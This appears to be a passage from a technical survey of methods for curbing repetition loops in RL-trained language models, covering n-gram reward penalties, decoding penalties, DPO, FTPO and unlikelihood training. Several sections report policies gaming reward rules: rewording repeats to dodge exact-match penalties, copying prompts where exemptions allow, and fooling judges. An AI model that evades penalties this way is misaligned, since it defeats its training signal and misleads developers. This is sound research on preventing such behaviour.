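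Even a narrow rule can easily penalise legitimate text. Part of ReasonXL's penalty applies to runs of four or more identical characters, which are a good indicator of broken output but also occur in numbers such as 10000.

One way to avoid penalising code and formulas is to remove them before counting n-grams, as Zhang, Shan and colleagues did when they measured repetition in mathematical solutions. But if a training reward exempts them, the policy can repeat itself there without penalty. The StackLLaMA policy filled its answers with code fences, which a penalty that ignored code might have missed. It is safer to give code and formulas a higher limit, for instance by allowing each n-gram a certain number of uses.

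Quotations from the prompt need a different rule. If the penalty counts only n-grams in the response, it begins the second time the response quotes the same passage. A developer could exempt n-grams that also occur in the prompt, but the policy could then copy the prompt repeatedly, much as Gandhi and colleagues' policy copied earlier turns of a conversation. Allowing two or three unpenalized copies would cover most legitimate uses.

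*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines such rules cautiously. A sentence counts as repeated only if it exactly matches an earlier one and has at least eight words, numbers or operators. The method exempts the passage that gives the final answer and everything after it, because a final answer restates a result from the working. A repeated sentence only makes an existing length penalty 10% larger. These limits protect legitimate text, but a policy with a strong incentive to repeat could probably still gain more reward from repeating than it loses.

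### Near-repeats

A policy can reduce an exact-match penalty by repeating itself less or by changing a few words in each copy. Changing a few words is often easier, and it lets the policy keep whatever reward the extra text was earning.

The policy in the PURE run switched to near-synonyms when exact loops stopped earning the correctness reward. LongWriter-Zero's policy kept writing slightly altered repeats despite a penalty for overlapping passages. A smaller n makes this kind of evasion harder because the policy must change more words, but it also penalises more legitimate repetition.

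A model that evaluates meaning could in principle catch paraphrased repetition. In one experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a judging model scores the policy's reasoning on a mathematics problem and flags reasoning that goes in circles. A flagged response loses 0.3 points unless it reaches the exact answer, and the total score can't fall below zero.

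Both conditions leave gaps. A response that loops but still reaches the right answer is not penalized, and such responses appeared just before the PURE run collapsed. A wrong response with a reward of 0.1 can lose only 0.1, so the penalty is weakest for the worst responses. The judge can also make mistakes, as Gandhi and colleagues' judge did when it rewarded repetitive monologues. A developer could use n-gram counts to catch exact loops and a judge to catch reworded ones.

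### Penalties during sampling

"Repetition penalty" is also the name of a common setting for text generation, which works quite differently. A decoding penalty changes the probabilities of tokens while the model writes and leaves its weights alone. *MAGA-Bench* (2026) gives formulas for three versions. At a temperature of 1, they change the logit x of a token that has already appeared as follows:

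| Decoding penalty | New logit |
|---|---|
| repetition | x / θ, with θ above 1 |
| presence | x − α |
| frequency | x − β · (number of earlier uses) |

All three decoding penalties act on single tokens, so they make a comma or a variable name less likely along with the words in a loop. They also have an effect only while they are turned on. A penalty in the reward acts only through training, so if it works, the model loops less even with ordinary sampling settings.

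Using a decoding penalty to generate rollouts can also hide the problem. If the sampler prevents most loops, few appear in the rollouts that the reward scores, so training does little to discourage them and the model may still tend to loop without the decoding penalty.

*Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse* (2025), a developer's training log, describes an attempt of this kind. The developer was training an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model to write code that solves ARC puzzles, in which the solver must find the rule behind a set of coloured grids. After several thousand steps, the model began repeating text until it reached the length limit, and the reward collapsed. The developer set a "repetition penalty" of 1.05 in some runs and 1.02 in others. This setting is θ in the table above, not a deduction from the reward. The developer mentioned a reward penalty for repeated n-grams only as an idea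 for later.

The decoding penalty prevented the collapse in some runs, but the reward then stopped improving. Other runs collapsed anyway. The model also began producing gibberish after the developer added the penalty, and the developer suspected that it was getting one token wrong and then stopped doing its task.

The penalty could plausibly cause such errors. At θ = 1.05, a token with a logit of 20 drops to 19.05, which divides its odds relative to an unused token by about 2.6. Code needs the same brackets, keywords and variable names repeatedly, and the penalty makes each of them less likely after its first use. The log contains no otherwise identical run without the penalty, so it isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

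## Looping outputs used as negative training examples

A developer can collect looping text and use it as examples of bad responses in training, instead of writing a rule that defines repetition. A rule such as an n-gram penalty misses loops whose copies differ slightly, but a model trained on examples could in principle learn to recognise them. The examples can go into the reward model's training data, so that loops score lower, or into the policy's, so that it writes fewer loops.

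### Repetitive negatives in reward-model data

The training data for the reward model in the PURE run contained no repetitive patterns, and the model did not penalise them. One remedy is to add pairs in which a normal response is preferred to a looping one. These pairs need no human labels, because a developer can make the looping response by repeating part of a good one and already knows which is worse. If the reward model scores the two equally, the Bradley-Terry loss on the pair is ln 2, or about 0.69, and training pushes the scores apart. Once the normal response scores three points higher, the loss is about 0.05 and the pair has little further effect.

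No published study appears to have trained a reward model on human preferences with looping outputs added as negative examples, run RLHF against it and measured repetition. The closest is *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning* (Solway, 2024), which used no human preferences and trained Llama 2 to summarise conversations and news articles. The reward model's good examples were the datasets' own summaries, and its bad examples were of five kinds: random tokens, summaries of other texts, summaries with their words shuffled, copies of the input, and summaries that begin correctly but end in repetition. Every token was assigned a value of 1 in a good example and 0 in a bad one. Solway then trained the policy with PPO.

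A good summary and its repetitive version begin identically, so the reward model can't distinguish them in the shared opening. Each bad example had a fifth of the weight of a good one, so the best prediction for a token in that opening is about 1 / (1 + 0.2), or 0.83. Once the repetition begins, the best prediction is 0, so a repeated token neither raises nor lowers the return.

Solway also subtracted 2.5 points for each token beyond the length of the dataset's summary. Since a token could add only about 1 point, this penalty alone meant that long loops lowered the total reward. The policy's summaries of conversations were on average 2.9 words longer than the dataset's, compared with 12.7 for a model trained only to imitate the dataset. The imitating model often repeated parts of the input and of its own output, and cutting off its output at the first line break largely closed the gap in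 quality between it and the policy. Solway reports no repetition rate and no run without the repetitive examples, so the improvement can't be attributed to those examples.

Artificial loops may also be too easy to detect. Pang and colleagues' Sudoku classifier learned to reject random grids with repeats but still gave fairly high scores to the policy's grids with repeats. A reward model trained on pasted copies could fail in the same way. Loops collected from the policy would be more realistic, but developers would have to keep collecting them as the policy changed.

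### Preference pairs for the policy

Looping responses can also serve as the rejected answers in DPO, which needs no separate reward model. With y_c and y_r again standing for the preferred and rejected responses, the DPO loss is

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)) − log(π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r))]).

The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with β · log(π / π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. If the rejected response is a loop and the preferred response is normal, training makes the loop less likely relative to the normal response.

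Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, applied DPO to loops in their own 7-billion and 29-billion-parameter models. They searched an archive of responses for three patterns:

- multiple repetitions: a passage of more than 20 characters that occurs at least seven times
- tandem repetitions: a passage of more than 100 characters that occurs at least twice in a row
- cycles: text that repeats until the model runs out of context.

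They paired these responses with loop-free responses to the same prompts, which gave about 40,000 pairs. They kept only pairs in which both responses were about as predictable to the model being trained as its own typical output. This left about 7,000 pairs for the smaller model and 6,000 for the larger one. The test prompts tended to cause repetition.

| Model | Cycles before | Cycles after | Repetitions before | Repetitions after |
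|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.19% | 0.42% | 11.7% | 3.55% |
| 29B | 9.41% | 2.42% | 20.43% | 8.71% |

Cycles became roughly four to five times rarer and other repetitions two to three times rarer. Kutalev and Markoff don't compare these results with those from DPO on ordinary pairs, so some of the reduction may have come from preference training in general.

The filter was probably weak for looping responses because it used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a response has 100 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10, followed by 900 looping tokens with a probability of 0.99 each. Its overall perplexity is only 1.27, so it would pass even if the model would never have written the opening. The filter may therefore have kept some loops that only another model would have started.

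Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes using both loop detection and an LLM judge to choose preference pairs. The model wrote six responses to each prompt, and the one the judge scored highest became the preferred response. The rejected response was normally the one with the lowest score, but if a response looped, it was rejected whatever its score. This protects against a judge that fails to penalise repetition, as long as the loop detector works.

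### Training towards and away from repetition

A more direct test is to train the same model on the same pairs in both directions. Wang, Yang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (August 2026). To make the pairs, they cut each repetitive response after the first copy of the repeated text and had a larger Llama model write a new continuation. They aimed for a total length within 20% of the original so that length would not be an easy way to tell the two apart. They did not check whether the repaired responses were free of repetition.

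This gave 755,920 pairs. The preferred response was the repetitive one in the "up" condition and the repaired one in the "down" condition. The researchers trained the policy directly with DPO and used no reward model, although they call the method "reward optimization" and label some of their files "RL". They also trained models to imitate either the repetitive or the repaired responses, then applied DPO to those models as well.

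| Training | Direction | Probability given to repetitive text | 3-gram repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| imitation | up | 0.968 | 0.723 |
| imitation | down | 0.920 | 0.372 |
| DPO | up | 0.918 | 0.403 |
| DPO | down | 0.885 | 0.434 |
| imitation, then DPO | up | 0.967 | 0.942 |
| imitation, then DPO | down | 0.596 | 0.565 |

With DPO alone, the model trained to avoid repetition had a slightly higher repetition rate than the model trained to prefer it. It gave repetitive text a lower probability, though, so the training had some of its intended effect. This mismatch between probability and repetition rate was larger in the models trained by imitation first. Adding DPO against repetition cut the probability of repetitive text from 0.920 to 0.596, but the repetition rate rose from 0.372 to 0.565.

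The repetition rate is a crude measure because it counts sequences of three characters. Ordinary English often reuses sequences such as "the" and "ing", and longer texts reuse them more. The difference between 0.403 and 0.434 may therefore have nothing to do with loops, although 0.942 is hard to explain without them. The results also don't include a rate for the untrained model, so they don't show whether DPO alone reduced repetition.

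The DPO-only training was also light, with 60 updates of 128 pairs (about 1% of the data) at a twentieth of the learning rate used for imitation. Most of the repetitive responses came from existing collections and may not have resembled the loops that Llama-3.1-8B produces on its own. Making those responses less likely wouldn't necessarily prevent other loops. Wang and colleagues designed the study to compare how the two kinds of training change a model internally, and it is inconclusive as a test of negative examples.

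### Final token preference optimisation

Ordinary DPO compares whole responses, but a loop may depend on a single choice of token. Final token preference optimisation (FTPO) trains only on the token where the loop begins. Its inventors used it to reduce overused phrases, and Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) adapted it to loops. *Jais 3* (November 2026), from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and its partners, describes using Liquid AI's recipe on six Arabic-focused models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters.

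Each model supplied its own negative examples:

1. It answered prompts at temperatures of 0.1 to 0.4, where loops are most common.
2. A detector looked for a piece of text that occurred at least four times in a row and covered at least 60 characters.
3. The first token of the second copy became the rejected token.
4. Up to 20 other tokens that the model had considered plausible at that position became the chosen tokens.

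If a model repeatedly writes "Wait, let me check", the rejected token is the second "Wait", and the chosen tokens might include "The" and "Since". The Jais team drew 12,000 such examples per model, sampling common loop openers less often so that a few words did not dominate. Filtering left between 10,530 and 11,486 examples per model.

Let Δ be the logit of a chosen token minus that of the rejected token. The loss for that chosen token is

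w · ln(1 + e^(2 − Δ)), where w = (2 − Δ) / 2, limited to values between 0 and 1.

| Δ | Odds of chosen over rejected | Weight w | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 1 | 4.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |

The loss falls to zero once the chosen token is about seven times as likely as the rejected one, so training doesn't suppress "Wait" indefinitely. A second term penalises changes to the logits of all other tokens. The logits of the chosen and rejected tokens can each change by up to 0.5 without penalty, and beyond that the penalty is weaker than for the rest of the vocabulary.

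Negative advantages in reinforcement learning hardly change the near-certain tokens deep inside a loop, and GRPO may dilute them by dividing by the length of the response. FTPO avoids both problems because it puts all the weight on the token that starts the loop.

The Jais team stopped training when, on average, 35% of the chosen tokens were more likely than the rejected one. That can be enough, because at low temperature the model avoids the loop if even one alternative is clearly more likely than the token that starts the loop. Liquid AI found that longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. In its own tests, training reduced the loop rate from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding.

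The next table shows the share of the Jais models' responses that contained loops, averaged over temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The 3,061 test prompts did not overlap with those used to find training examples.

| Model size | Before FTPO | After FTPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7B | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7B | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32B | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
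| 36B | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375B | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

This evidence is much stronger than that from the DPO studies, because the reduction is large in all six models and the team measured it directly before and after the FTPO stage. The main weakness is that the same detector selected the training examples and measured the result. The detector finds exact copies, so a model that had learned to reword each copy, as the policy in the PURE run did, would appear to have improved. However, the 7B model gained about two points on Arabic benchmarks after FTPO, which suggests that at least some of its former loops had become useful answers.

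These results don't show how FTPO would perform in RLHF. The reinforcement learning that followed used rules instead of a learned reward model, and its reward for following instructions penalized repetition. If a reward model rewarded loops, FTPO might only delay them. In the earlier illustration, where each update triples the odds of a loop, starting from 1.2% instead of 13.8% delays its spread by ln 13.2 / ln 3, or about 2.3 updates.

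### Negative examples during reinforcement learning

Developers can also keep working against loops while reinforcement learning is under way. *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes doing so in RLHF proper, with a reward model trained on human preferences. The developers combined PPO with unlikelihood training, which uses the policy's own repetitions as negative examples. For a repeated token with probability p, it typically adds the loss

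−log(1 − p).

Unlikelihood training pushes down a token's logit in proportion to the token's probability p, whereas a negative advantage pushes it down in proportion to 1 − p. At p = 0.9975, the push from unlikelihood training is about 400 times as strong as that from an advantage of −1, so it can work even deep inside a loop. The developers report that it effectively reduced repetition with little extra computation. However, it doesn't change the reward model, so any reward for repetition still encourages the model to repeat itself.

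If loops are rare, the policy may not produce enough of them to learn from. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by deliberately steering the model into repetition with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They then added one repetitive response to each group of rollouts as a negative example.

Suppose seven normal responses to a prompt all score 1. Their advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. Adding a looping response that scores 0 lowers the average to 0.875. Each normal response then has an advantage of 0.125, and the looping response has an advantage of −0.875.

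Deng and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, on about 10,000 held-out prompts. The share of responses with endless repetition fell sharply early in training and reached a very low level, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly. The effect on other abilities was mixed. On MGSM, a multilingual school mathematics test, the largest model's accuracy rose from 76.56% to 82.40%, compared with 77.64% under ordinary reinforcement learning. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, all three models scored 0.7 to 2.1 points lower than before training.
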